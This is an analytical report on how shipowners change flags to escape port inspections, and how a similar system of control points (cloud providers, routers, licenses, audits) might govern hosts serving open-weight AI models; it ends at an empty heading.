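Because a ship's flag and its certifier, called a classification society, both affect how often inspectors board it, owners can try to improve its rating by changing them instead of repairing the ship. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, tested this with six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. Using a bivariate probit model, which estimates two related yes-or-no outcomes together, they found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change both flag and classification society, as were ships that had done so before.

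Changing flags can make inspections less frequent under the current points system. A 20-year-old bulk carrier with two recent detentions has two points for its type, one for its age and one for its record, or four in total. Vanuatu's flag raises the total to six, which makes the ship high-risk. Moving to Liberia's flag brings it back to four, which doubles the time between inspections. If the ship's company also has a poor record, the total is still six under Liberia's flag and the ship remains high-risk. The owner would then have to change the company as well, which is routine for groups that put each ship in a separate company.

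Cariou and Wolff's result doesn't prove that owners change flags to avoid inspectors. Old ships in poor condition often change hands, and the buyer may prefer a different flag. A strict registry or classification society may also expel a bad ship, in which case the change is a sign that the system is working.

The 2024 directive will make changing flags less useful. It cuts the points for a risky type of ship from two to one, but adds a point for an inspection that found more than six defects and another for an inspection that found more than two pollution-related defects. An owner can't shed the new points by changing the flag, because they depend on the ship's own record. That record could then contribute three points instead of one.

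Some owners now avoid port-state control altogether. The annual report for 2025 warns of possibly substandard ships that pass through members' coastal waters without entering their ports, and so are never selected for inspection. It also describes a rise in "false flags" and fraudulent certificates. A ship with a fraudulent registration may have no flag state responsible for it. Port-state control works on ordinary trade because a ship banned from European ports loses valuable business, but a ban is much less of a deterrent to owners whose ships can make money elsewhere.

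## Whether ship standards rose or fell

Open registries make it easy for shipowners to avoid a strict government by registering their ships in another country, but port inspections make substandard ships costly to run. Scholars, unions and shipowners disagree about which has done more to shape standards at sea. Their disagreement is relevant to the last step of the arbitrage claim, in which governments loosen their rules because businesses can go elsewhere.

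### Down, up or toward the middle

In *Globalisation and de-regulation in the maritime industry*, Alderton and Winchester (2002) argued that open registries had harmed seafarers, because owners used them to recruit cheaper crews from developing countries. They built a flag-state conformance index to compare governments, combining many measures of a state's capacity to set and enforce rules for its ships. In *Flag State Audit 2003*, Winchester and Alderton (2003) then graded 37 registers in five categories and sorted them into four bands. Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and ten others fell in the "modest" band. Only Cambodia and Saint Vincent ranked lower, in the "poor" band.

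Winchester blamed a market for flags in which the profit motive works against regulation, and said the newest registries "mop up" ships that Panama and Liberia consider too risky. If so, standards could fall without any existing registry changing its rules, because each new registry accepts ships that the others refuse.

The International Transport Workers' Federation, which opposes open registries, commissioned the original audit in 1999, and its affiliates could comment before publication. The Cardiff University researchers repeated the full audit in 2002. They gave crew matters the same weight as technical ones, and they rated governments' capacity to regulate rather than the condition of their ships. Their top band included the second registers of Denmark, Germany and Norway, so the older maritime countries had apparently not copied the weakest registries when they competed with them.

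DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, argued that open registration can start a race to the bottom, but that governments, international organizations and unions can also shut low-standard ships out of the benefits of world trade. They do this through port inspections, union action against badly run ships, and trade restrictions on goods obtained in breach of international agreements. Open registries then have to raise their standards, while the traditional countries lower theirs somewhat through second registers. DeSombre called the result a competition for the middle ground.

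Bemfeld's Cardiff thesis, *States, Ships, and Secondary Registers* (2007), offers some support for the second half of that theory. It compared second registers with their parent countries' national registers, using detention rates and crew nationalities, and studied the Isle of Man in detail. Bemfeld concluded that moving offshore does not necessarily mean deregulation. Barrows (2009), in *Racing to the Top . . . at Last*, was more optimistic about safety rules.

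Shipowners are more optimistic still. In *When assessing the quality of a flag State's performance* (2026), the International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association for shipowners, calls the distinction between open and traditional registries unhelpful. It concedes that open registries raised serious concerns in the 1990s, and credits the improvement to the IMO's audits of flag states and to port inspections that target badly performing flags. The chamber's members use open registries, and it issued the statement while defending those registries before an American regulator.

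That regulator is the Federal Maritime Commission, which oversees competition in ocean shipping. In May 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether foreign registries harm American trade. In its *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025), the commission accuses some countries of a "race to the bottom", in which they cut the cost of registration below what proper oversight requires. The transport workers' federation backed the inquiry, according to Marine Link's *ITF Backs US Investigation into Flags of Convenience, Calls for Industry-Wide Accountability* (2025).

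The Commission's best-known example is a poor one. The container ship *Dali* lost power in March 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. The Commission links it to the Marshall Islands but acknowledges that it flew Singapore's flag. European inspectors detain Singapore-flagged ships after only 1.6% of inspections, one of the lowest rates among large flags. The *APL Qingdao*, which lost power near a New York bridge less than two weeks later, flew the flag of Malta, whose detention rate is 2.8%. The incidents show how much damage one failure can do, but not that a lenient registry caused either one.

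The Federal Maritime Commission does not appear to have reported the findings of its flags of convenience inquiry as of early December 2026. It received about 40 comments by the August 2025 deadline, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025). In April 2026 the Commission's *64th Annual Report* described the inquiry as ongoing. Around the middle of that year, Chairman DiBella said in *Testimony of Chairman DiBella Before Congress* that staff were reviewing the comments and deciding on next steps.

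### What European inspectors found from 2023 to 2025

The current Paris lists allow a rough test of these claims. The table gives the share of inspections that ended in detention for some of the flags in the debate, calculated from the Paris MoU's three-year totals.

| Flag | Inspections | Ended in detention | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 2.5% | White |
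| United Kingdom | 696 | 2.7% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 2.8% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 11.6% | Black |
| Vanuatu | 339 | 14.2% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 31.9% | Black |

The chamber is right that the old distinction explains less than it used to, and a shipper can now infer little about a ship's condition from the fact that it flies a foreign flag. Malta and the Bahamas do about as well as Greece and Britain, and the Marshall Islands is not far behind. Norway's rate is less than a quarter of Panama's, which is less than a fifth of Cameroon's.

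The chamber exaggerates, however, when it says that the Bahamas, Liberia and the Marshall Islands oversee "the very highest standards". The average rate for all rated flags was 3.9%, so Liberia is slightly worse than average and Panama clearly worse, although both are on the white list under the 7% yardstick.

Seven of the 13 registers that Winchester and Alderton called "modest" in 2003 are on the white list today, including those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Lebanon is on the grey list, Belize and Vanuatu are on the black list, and the other three have no rating. Inspectors detained ships from the seven white-listed registers in 4.2% of inspections, compared with 1.7% for nine older European maritime countries combined (Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden). That gap may overstate the difference in oversight, since the lists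 do not adjust for the age or type of ships. The European figures probably include ships in the Danish, German and Norwegian second registers, because the lists have only one entry for each of those countries. If so, second registers have not worsened their parent countries' records much.

Both findings fit DeSombre's account better than a simple race to the bottom. The large open registries are now within a few percentage points of the traditional flags. But the ten black-listed flags are far from the middle, as they had 5% of the inspections and 20% of the detentions.

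#### The trend since 2008

A single set of lists can't show whether standards rose. If flags were converging, the gap between the best and the worst should be shrinking. Vuillemey found that in Paris inspections from 2008 to 2018, a flag at the 90th percentile, near the worst end, had a detention rate of 16%. The same calculation on the latest lists gives about 14%, but the two sets of flags differ, so this is at most weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

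Ships under white-listed flags accounted for about 91% of the inspections in 2014 and 2015 that Graziano and colleagues analyzed, and inspectors detained 2.7% of them. In the latest three years, those ships accounted for 92% of inspections and 3.2% were detained. The region's overall detention rate has also changed little, at 4.25% in 2022, 4.03% in 2024 and 4.18% in 2025, according to the Paris MoU. Inspectors may have become stricter or better at picking out bad ships, which would hide an improvement. Still, these figures show no sign of a race to the top in the past decade. If the large registries improved as much as the chamber believes, they probably did so mostly before then.

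Detentions can also reflect politics. DiBella has accused China of using port inspections to pressure Panama, according to The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships*. China does not belong to the Paris agreement, so this would not affect the figures above, but it would distort any worldwide count of detentions by flag.

Ship losses would be a better measure, because they don't depend on an inspector's judgment. Vuillemey argues that open registries have left the world with older, riskier ships that are more likely to be lost, but the study tests owners, flags and scrapping, not loss rates. Owners scrapped 1,674 of the 1,715 large ships in its sample, which leaves 41 lost at sea in 20 years. The sample includes only ships that were scrapped or lost, so it can't show what share of any flag's ships sank.

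### Pollution rules and liability

European inspectors hold every ship to the main pollution conventions, but flag states differ widely in which conventions they have ratified. Some have ratified all eight IMO conventions that Vuillemey classifies as environmental, and others have ratified none.

Ports have more trouble enforcing rules on who pays for damage, because the money has to come from an owner or insurer after the accident. One remedy is to require proof of insurance from every ship, whatever its flag, as a 2010 protocol on hazardous cargoes such as chemicals will do. BIMCO's *IMO LEG 114* (2026), a report by a shipping industry association, estimates that 65,000 ships will need insurance certificates, including ships from countries that have not joined. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified the protocol together in April 2026, and BIMCO expects it to take effect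 in November 2027, 17 years after governments agreed on the text. Owners will then have less reason to choose a flag for its weak liability rules.

The IMO's legal committee concluded in April 2026 that existing liability rules do not adequately cover accidents involving fuels such as ammonia and hydrogen, which some owners want to use in place of oil. This gap exists under every flag, so it results from slow rule-making rather than competition between registries.

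### Crews

The case for a decline is strongest on labor standards, because owners used open registries largely to hire cheaper crews, and port inspectors do not enforce European wages. Problems with health protection, medical care and welfare made up 10.0% of the defects that Paris MoU inspectors recorded in 2025, and faulty employment agreements made up another 1.3%. Fire safety was the largest category that the Paris MoU highlighted, at 16.8%.

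The worst cases are abandonments, in which an owner stops paying a crew and leaves them aboard without the means to get home. Maritimafrica's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration*, which reprints an IMO statement, reports 410 new cases in 2025, affecting more than 6,000 seafarers. BIMCO gives 310 for the same year, and both call their totals a record.

International labor rules require shipowners to carry insurance or another financial guarantee for abandoned crews, but in 185 of the 410 cases the owner had neither. A flag state that checked for a guarantee before registering a ship, and kept checking, should have prevented many of those failures, so they are better evidence of weak oversight than the total number of cases. Reporting may also have improved, and the IMO's figures do not show which flags the ships flew.

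Abandoned ships can endanger people ashore as well. Vuillemey gives the example of the *Rhosus*, whose owner left it in Beirut with a dangerous cargo. The cargo exploded in 2020, killing about 180 people and injuring 6,000.

### Flags for the last voyage

Owners' choice of flag has lowered standards most clearly in how ships are scrapped. In 2019 shipbreakers in Chittagong in Bangladesh, Alang in India and Gadani in Pakistan dismantled close to 90% of the world's scrapped tonnage. There, owners run ships onto a beach, where workers take them apart for steel and other materials. Several workers die each year, and toxic waste and leftover oil run into the sea.

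A shipping group that wants to avoid blame for scrapping a ship on a beach can sell it to a "cash buyer", a dealer in old ships bought for scrap. The dealer typically puts the ship in a small company, changes its name and flag, and sends it to the beach. The group collects the scrap value and can say it did not know where the ship was going.

Vuillemey counted a ship as having a "last-voyage flag" if it changed flag in the three months before scrapping. The share of scrapped ships with such a flag was 4.9% in 2000, zero in 2005, 63.6% in 2018 and 55.2% in 2019. Of the 504 ships with one, 434 changed flag in the month of scrapping or the month before. Ships with last-voyage flags often changed name and owner at about the same time, and their new flags had much worse inspection records than their old ones.

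A change of flag after a sale can be innocent, but before 2005 ships went to the beaches without changing flags. Vuillemey attributes the shift to growing pressure on shipping groups from governments, campaigners and investors. Norway's government pension fund, for instance, dropped several shipping companies in 2018 over beaching. From December 31, 2018, the EU also required ships above 500 gross tons under its members' flags to go to approved recycling yards. The share of last-voyage flags had already peaked by then, so the EU rule can't be the main cause, though owners knew it was coming.

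The EU rule depends on a ship's flag, so an owner can escape it by changing the flag before scrapping the ship. Port inspectors have little power to stop this because a ship on its way to a scrapping beach has no future business to lose.

In 2019, Palau had less than 0.001% of the world fleet but supplied 59.5% of last-voyage flags. Vuillemey thinks Palau's registry probably exists for this purpose. That may have been true then, but European inspectors examined Palau-flagged ships 517 times from 2023 to 2025, so the registry now also includes working ships. Its place on the black list suggests that these ships are of poor quality.

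Changing flags for the last voyage affected who could be held responsible, but Vuillemey's data show that it did not make the scrapping itself much dirtier, since nearly all the ships in the sample ended up on the same beaches. Only 17% went to yards that a Japanese classification society had certified as meeting an international convention on ship recycling, and the EU had approved none of those yards.

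### Ships with false flags

Some owners have stopped using registries and claim a nationality their ships do not have. Fraudsters build websites that look like those of a national registry and sell forged certificates. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* describes owners who keep flying a flag after the registration has ended and others who alter the signal that broadcasts a ship's identity. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships using its flag without permission.

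Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* that the IMO's database listed 529 ships flying false flags by April 2026 and 587 by late November. The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), which carries a later IMO statement, refers only to ships that governments had identified by then, although some accounts treat the 529 as new cases from a single year. The database drops the label when a ship properly joins another register, so it shows only the current number, not how many ships have ever used a false flag.

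The 587 ships are about half a percent of a world fleet that The Maritime Executive puts at 112,500. They are also among the least supervised. 356 of the 529 listed in April had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. Nobody had certified those ships as fit to sail. Nearly 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags. One is the landlocked Kyrgyz Republic, according to The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*.

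Sanctions explain much of the recent growth. Western governments have restricted trade in Russian oil and other cargoes, but a "shadow fleet" of tankers with hidden owners still carries them. According to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*, the maritime data company Windward counted more than 2,100 ships in sanctioned trades in early 2026. Windward also found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags, 88% of them linked to Western sanctions. Even if all 290 belonged to the shadow fleet, they would be only about one in seven of its ships, so the rest presumably have a genuine registration somewhere.

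Shadow fleet owners want to carry cargo that the strict countries have forbidden, for customers who will pay for it, so European port bans do little to deter them. The fleet is therefore a poor example of a race to the bottom on price, in which owners look for rules that are slightly cheaper to follow.

#### Guidelines and boardings

The IMO's legal committee approved the first international guidelines on ship registration in April 2026, a year ahead of schedule. The non-binding guidelines advise registries to verify a ship's owner, identity, insurance and classification, and to control who may register ships on a country's behalf. Careful registries were probably doing most of this already, and the operators of fake ones will ignore it. The guidelines could still help small governments that have let a private company run their registry and lost track of what it does.

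The Federal Maritime Commission doubts that the IMO can do much, because the IMO cannot punish a country that neglects its registry. By January 2025, only 62 member states had answered the IMO's request for the names and contact details of their registration offices, the minimum needed to tell a real registry from a fake one. The Commission also argues that publicly naming suspect countries often makes the ships go further into hiding.

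European governments have turned to force. Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless. On December 1, 2026, an EU naval force used this power to board the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. The Maritime Executive's *CREA* reported in September that a research group saw results from Europe's crackdown on false-flagged tankers.

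Owners of these tankers can respond by registering them under a real flag whose government will protect them. The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet* describes how Russia is speeding up registration to shield ships. A tanker that joins the Russian register is no longer stateless, so a foreign navy can't board it on that ground. The government responsible for inspecting the tanker also needs its oil delivered.

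## Where AI inference could be inspected, as ships are in port

European inspectors have much more power over ordinary cargo ships, whose owners lose money when they can't unload, than over tankers that never enter a European port. Inspecting AI hosts in a similar way would require a control point that inference must pass through to reach customers, where someone can impose conditions.

### What makes a port effective

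Port inspections depend on four features:

1. Ships must call there. A ship carrying grain to Rotterdam has to dock at Rotterdam or somewhere near it, whatever flag it flies.
2. Inspectors can see defects, because they can board the ship and test its equipment.
3. Detention is costly. A ship that can't sail earns nothing, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the whole region.
4. Inspectors share records, so an owner can't escape a bad result in Spain by sending the ship to Belgium.

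Port inspections and certificates have limits even in shipping, since some ports are more lenient than others and some crews have valid certificates for equipment that doesn't work. The table compares ports with the places where someone could inspect AI hosts. The ratings are judgments about conditions in late 2026, not measurements.

| Control point | Must hosts pass through it? | Can it see missing safeguards? | Is a refusal costly to the host? | Are records shared? |
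|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ports, for comparison | Yes, to trade with the region | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud companies and data centers | Yes, unless the host owns its machines | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Chip suppliers | Only when a host or its landlord buys chips | No | Yes, but slowly | No |
| Routers | Only for sales through routers | Partly | Yes, for small hosts | No |
| App stores | Rarely | Hardly | Rarely | No |
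| Payment firms | For card sales | Hardly | Yes | Yes, among banks |
| Business and government buyers | Only to sell to them | Yes, if the contract allows audits | For some hosts | Partly |
| Network blocking | Only for direct sales in that country | No | In large markets | No |
| Developer's license | Yes, for that model | Yes, if the license allows a review | Only if courts enforce it | No |

### Cloud companies and chip suppliers

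Most small hosts rent their machines from a cloud company or data center, which can shut them down. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and which building the chips are in. Heim and colleagues, cited by Ansari, argue that such companies could keep records, verify claims and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. The American chip rule of November 2026 already gives data centers a reason to find out who their large customers are.

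A data center can't normally see whether a customer runs a misuse filter, because customers expect their software to be private. One possible remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that can issue signed proof of what code it is running. If that code included a filter, a regulator could confirm this without reading anyone's prompts. Nvidia documents this feature for its H100 and B200 chips. Ansari found in May 2026 that none of four large American vendors offered such proof through the interfaces customers use to reach models, and estimated that they could add it within two to three years.

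Such a proof covers only the machine that issues it. A dishonest host could show an inspector one sealed server and send most of its traffic to others. Preventing this would require a certificate for every answer, tied to the model and the machine that produced it. Ansari estimates that such certificates are five to ten years away.

A host can avoid a strict data center by renting in another country, buying its own chips, or dividing its work among several sites. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that companies can spread inference over many locations much more easily than training, so governments that watch only the largest data centers will miss some inference.

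Chip suppliers lose their power over a host once it has its chips. In the Lawfare essay *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a treaty on advanced chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a body that could inspect sites in every member country. Ansari thinks arms control suits training, which takes place at a few large facilities, better than inference, which consists of huge numbers of small transactions. An arms inspector could count the chips in a building, but that would not reveal whether the host checks its customers.

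### Routers, app stores and payment firms

Routers are the closest equivalent to ports for cheap models sold by small hosts, the part of the market where hosts have the strongest reason to drop safeguards. A router can read each prompt and answer, send test requests and stop using a host within seconds. OpenRouter already measures hosts' speed, outages and handling of tool calls, and it could add a test of their misuse filters. But it couldn't see a host's logs or how the host checks its direct customers.

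How much business a host would lose by failing the test depends on how the router used the result. If OpenRouter treated a host that failed as if its price were 20% higher, then among ten hosts with equal prices, that host's chance of receiving each request would drop from 10% to about 7%. That would not deter the host in the earlier example, which sells 1 trillion tokens a month at 40 cents per million and could lose up to 54% of its customers and still gain by dropping its safeguards. To take away that many requests, the router would have to treat the host's price as about 52% higher, or stop using the host.

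A router could also run the filter itself, so it would matter less whether the host had one. Large cloud platforms already add safeguards to other companies' models. Ansari's example is Google's Vertex AI, which screens images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. For some of the most capable models, Google also keeps prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of the developer's policy.

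Ansari considers such platforms the strongest place to govern inference. Ten of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy are primary tools for a platform, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting under a treaty and one for companies regulating themselves. These ratings are based on platforms such as Amazon's and Google's, which run the models on their own machines. OpenRouter passes requests to hosts it doesn't control, so it has fewer ways to enforce a rule.

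A host can avoid a strict router by selling directly or through another router, and customers can switch routers almost as easily. Opper's *GLM-5.3*, a page from a competing router, advertises compatibility with OpenAI's software kit, so many customers could switch by changing little more than an address and a key. The page shows each host's region, price and data retention, but has no column for misuse safeguards. If only one router imposed strict tests, it would probably lose customers to competitors. A law covering every router that sells in a large market would work better, and would leave a government far fewer companies to supervise than regulating hosts one by one.

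App stores matter much less. Apple and Google can remove a chat app, as happened to DeepSeek's in Italy, but most hosts sell access to software developers and have no app to remove.

Payment firms have more power. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, lost its card processor over sexually explicit images, even though it had recently tightened its rules to satisfy payment firms. Banks also share records through a Mastercard list of merchants dropped for reasons such as fraud, which they check before accepting a new merchant. But a payment firm sees a merchant's name, complaints and refunds, not the prompts customers send, and it mainly wants to avoid fraud and scandal. A host can also avoid card payments by accepting bank transfers or cryptocurrency. If it sells through a router, the customer pays the router, and the card company may never deal with the host.

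### Buyers who inspect their suppliers

Oil companies inspect tankers they don't own, and since 1993 they have shared the results through an industry association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum. An accredited inspector boards a tanker, and the report goes into a database that other oil companies can consult before they hire the ship. The reports contain no pass mark, so each company decides what it will accept. A tanker with bad reports loses access to some of the best-paying customers, wherever it is registered.

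Oil companies have a strong reason to vet tankers, because a spill damages the cargo owner's reputation as well as the shipowner's and can lead to a conviction. In December 1999 the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany while carrying fuel oil for the French company Total. French courts convicted Total, which neither owned nor ran the ship, partly because it had been careless in vetting the ship. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

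A company that buys inference has no comparable reason to check how its host treats other customers, because nobody will blame the company if a criminal uses the same host to write malware. Buyers do inspect what affects them. Ansari lists the certificates that Anthropic publishes for business customers, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which mostly concern information security. One of them, FedRAMP, is a shared record that lets a US federal agency rely on a security review another agency has already accepted.

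Governments could require misuse filters, customer checks and abuse monitoring in their own contracts, and large hosts that want government work would probably comply. Some might then run the same safeguards for all their customers, but others would set up a separate government service, as cloud companies already do. Small hosts that sell cheap tokens through routers have no government contracts to lose. A few oil companies buy much of the world's tanker transport, so they can exclude bad tankers. Inference has many small buyers, and most have neither the staff to inspect a host nor the bargaining power to insist on an inspection.

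### Blocking a host's address

A government can order internet providers to block a host's address. The providers can see where traffic goes and how much there is, but encryption hides the prompts and answers. Blocking can therefore serve only as a penalty, and the evidence against the host has to come from elsewhere.

Blocking a host's address is also a poor penalty for hosts that sell through routers. A French customer's computer connects only to the router, so blocking the host's address in France has no effect unless the router cooperates. Blocking the router would cut off hundreds of models to punish one host. A host that sells directly can change its address, and its customers can connect through another country with a virtual private network.

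Blocking works better for China because it approves services before they open to the public. Its regulator can block a foreign service for lacking approval, without having to find a fault in it. Other countries could copy this, but they would have to require a license for every AI service and block those without one, which would be a much larger intervention than inspecting hosts.

### The license on GLM-5.3

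The developer of an open-weight model can set conditions in its license, and Z.ai tried this in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model solved 105 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, a test of attacks on software, within a two-hour limit adjusted for each model's speed, while Kimi K3 solved 36.

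Z.ai published the weights in late August with a new license. Versions up to GLM-5.2 had used the MIT license, which lets anyone do almost anything with the software. An added clause, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), requires some companies to pass Z.ai's security review before using the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. The clause applies to a company if it or any of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. The scope and method of the review are to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI".

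According to *GLM-5.3*, the IT firm noze's reading of the license file, the clause covers companies that sell inference or fine-tuning and give customers meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. It exempts products that build the model into specific features for end users. It also exempts merely relaying requests to models that someone else hosts, which probably covers routers such as OpenRouter.

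Under the clause, the largest cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, would have to pass the review before offering GLM-5.3 the way Amazon has offered an earlier version, GLM 5, on its Bedrock platform since March 2026 (AWS, *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). American companies might struggle to take part in the review at all, because Z.ai is on the U.S. Entity List and a security review could require them to hand over technical information.

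As a control on misuse, the clause targets the wrong companies. Big cloud companies already have the most to lose from a scandal. Hosts such as DeepInfra and Novita, which compete on price for router traffic, earn far less than $10 billion and can use GLM-5.3 freely. The clause may serve Z.ai's commercial interests as well as safety, because the companies it can delay are also those best able to undercut Z.ai's own service.

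Counting affiliates' revenue stops cloud groups from using separate companies as shipping groups do, since a group can't avoid Z.ai's review by giving the model to a small subsidiary. But Brand and Lambert note that the English text doesn't define "affiliates". The Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law does define, so the two versions could differ on which companies count.

Z.ai would also have to discover a violation and persuade a court to act on it. The model's card showed about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. A large host could avoid the clause by offering GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters that Z.ai released under the ordinary MIT license. According to noze, by September 2 people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the larger model.

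Some other Chinese licenses are more restrictive. Brand and Lambert report that Kimi K3's license requires companies that run inference or fine-tuning services to sign a commercial agreement, and that MiniMax M3's requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and prohibits some uses. If Moonshot wrote safeguards into its agreements and audited them, its license would be a better control point for Kimi K3 than Z.ai's is for GLM-5.3. But a host that disliked the terms could switch to an MIT-licensed model of similar quality, so a developer that imposed strict terms alone would mostly lose hosts.

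Developers of closed models can keep checking customers after release. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had similar control only during its two-week delay before publishing the weights.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes putting pressure on governments through an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting agreed standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialized chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification, so that a country couldn't join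 and keep trading these goods with uncertified countries.

This would directly counter jurisdictional arbitrage. A host that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in certified ones and find it harder to buy chips. That country's government would have a reason to raise its standards, because one badly supervised host could endanger all of the country's AI exports. Panama's registry faces a milder form of this pressure when detentions of a few bad ships lead to more inspections for the rest.

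Finance has a working precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, assesses countries' controls on money laundering and lists those that fall short, and banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion. Ansari considers this system the closest existing model for inference because it relies on intermediaries to check huge numbers of transactions. Ansari thinks it survives attempts at evasion only because governments built international bodies to coordinate it.

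An import ban on inference would be hard to enforce because text carries no mark of the country that produced it, whereas a customs officer can see where a ship came from. Suppose a French company sells a writing assistant that runs on Kimi K3 through a router. The company may not know which host answered a given request, and the host may be incorporated in Singapore and run its machines in Malaysia. The rules would have to say which of the two countries needs the certificate, and would probably also have to require routers to record the country for each request. Ansari found that vendors' records show the region they sent a request to but do not prove where the chips that handled it were.

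The standards would be hard to write. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries ban certain uses outright while others permit them under conditions, so an agreement drafted in one style is hard to fit into the other's law. Duties to report incidents also differ in whether they specify who must receive the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends one. The study does give one example of a certification scheme added to older rules. In 2026 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, created one to go with its 2023 prohibitions.

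Politics is a larger obstacle. The United States might fail a strict test, since it doesn't generally require hosts to run misuse safeguards. Other governments are unlikely to ban American AI, because the United States is home to most of OpenRouter's hosts and supplies most of the world's AI chips. An organization that certified the United States anyway would have little authority over other countries. The Paris agreement began with European governments inspecting ships in their own ports, which didn't require Liberia's consent or a worldwide organization.

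### How the mechanisms fare against an uncooperative host

Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness assuming that the host cooperates, and also rated each mechanism against hosts at three levels of capability that try to defeat it.

| Host trying to defeat the mechanism | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Low capability | 9 |
| Medium capability | 2 |
| State-level | 0 |

The two methods that remain adequate at medium capability are trusted execution environments and cryptographic signatures on the actions that AI agents take. Both depend on cryptography more than on the host's honesty. Only trusted execution environments would help to check for a misuse filter, and vendors don't yet offer them through their model interfaces.

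Even the first row of the table seems to overstate the protection against hosts of open-weight models. Ansari rates output filters as adequate against a low-capability host but inadequate against a medium one, because a host that runs the model itself can switch them off. Every host of open-weight models runs the model itself, so a small company selling cheap tokens should probably count as at least a medium-capability adversary for this purpose.

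The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and agreed exactly on five, but nobody repeated the ratings against uncooperative hosts. Still, the direction of the results is plausible. Regulators could require most of these tools now, and companies that intend to comply would provide them, but regulators would have to test other companies from outside.

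### An illustration of a host audit

Outside tests could feed a public list like the Paris agreement's. The following example is an illustration, since nobody runs such a scheme.

Suppose auditors test a host 200 times over three years, or once every five or six days. They buy access like ordinary customers, because a host that recognized them could switch on its filter for their accounts alone. At the 7% failure rate that the Paris agreement uses as its yardstick for ships, the auditors would expect 14 failures. The formula gives limits of 7.6 and 20.4, so a host with 7 failures or fewer is on the white list, one with 8 to 20 is on the grey list, and one with more than 20 is on the black list.

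The wide margins around 14 allow for luck. A host whose true failure rate was 4% would have only a 45% chance of making the white list after 200 audits. With fewer than 50 audits, a host couldn't make the list even if it never failed. Auditors would therefore have to test small hosts as often as large ones, and someone would have to pay for the extra audits. Tencent's digit test cost almost nothing, but a misuse audit would need people to judge borderline answers.

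#### Who would set the 7%

Maritime authorities had decades of inspections to guide them when they chose the yardstick for ships. No one has measured how often hosts of open-weight models lack a working filter. If most lack one, a 7% yardstick would put nearly the whole industry on the black list, and the list wouldn't help a buyer choose between hosts. If the auditors set the yardstick near the industry's own average, they could reward bad hosts. At a yardstick of 50%, a host could fail 87 of its 200 audits and still be on the white list.

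Each candidate for inspector has a conflict of interest. Routers would lose business if they blacklisted their cheapest hosts, developers compete with the hosts they would be judging, and governments may want to protect companies at home. A group of government AI safety institutes would probably have the most technical skill and the least commercial interest. The Paris agreement on ship inspections suggests that a small group could start without waiting for the rest of the world, provided its members had some control over access to their markets.

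#### What counts as a failure

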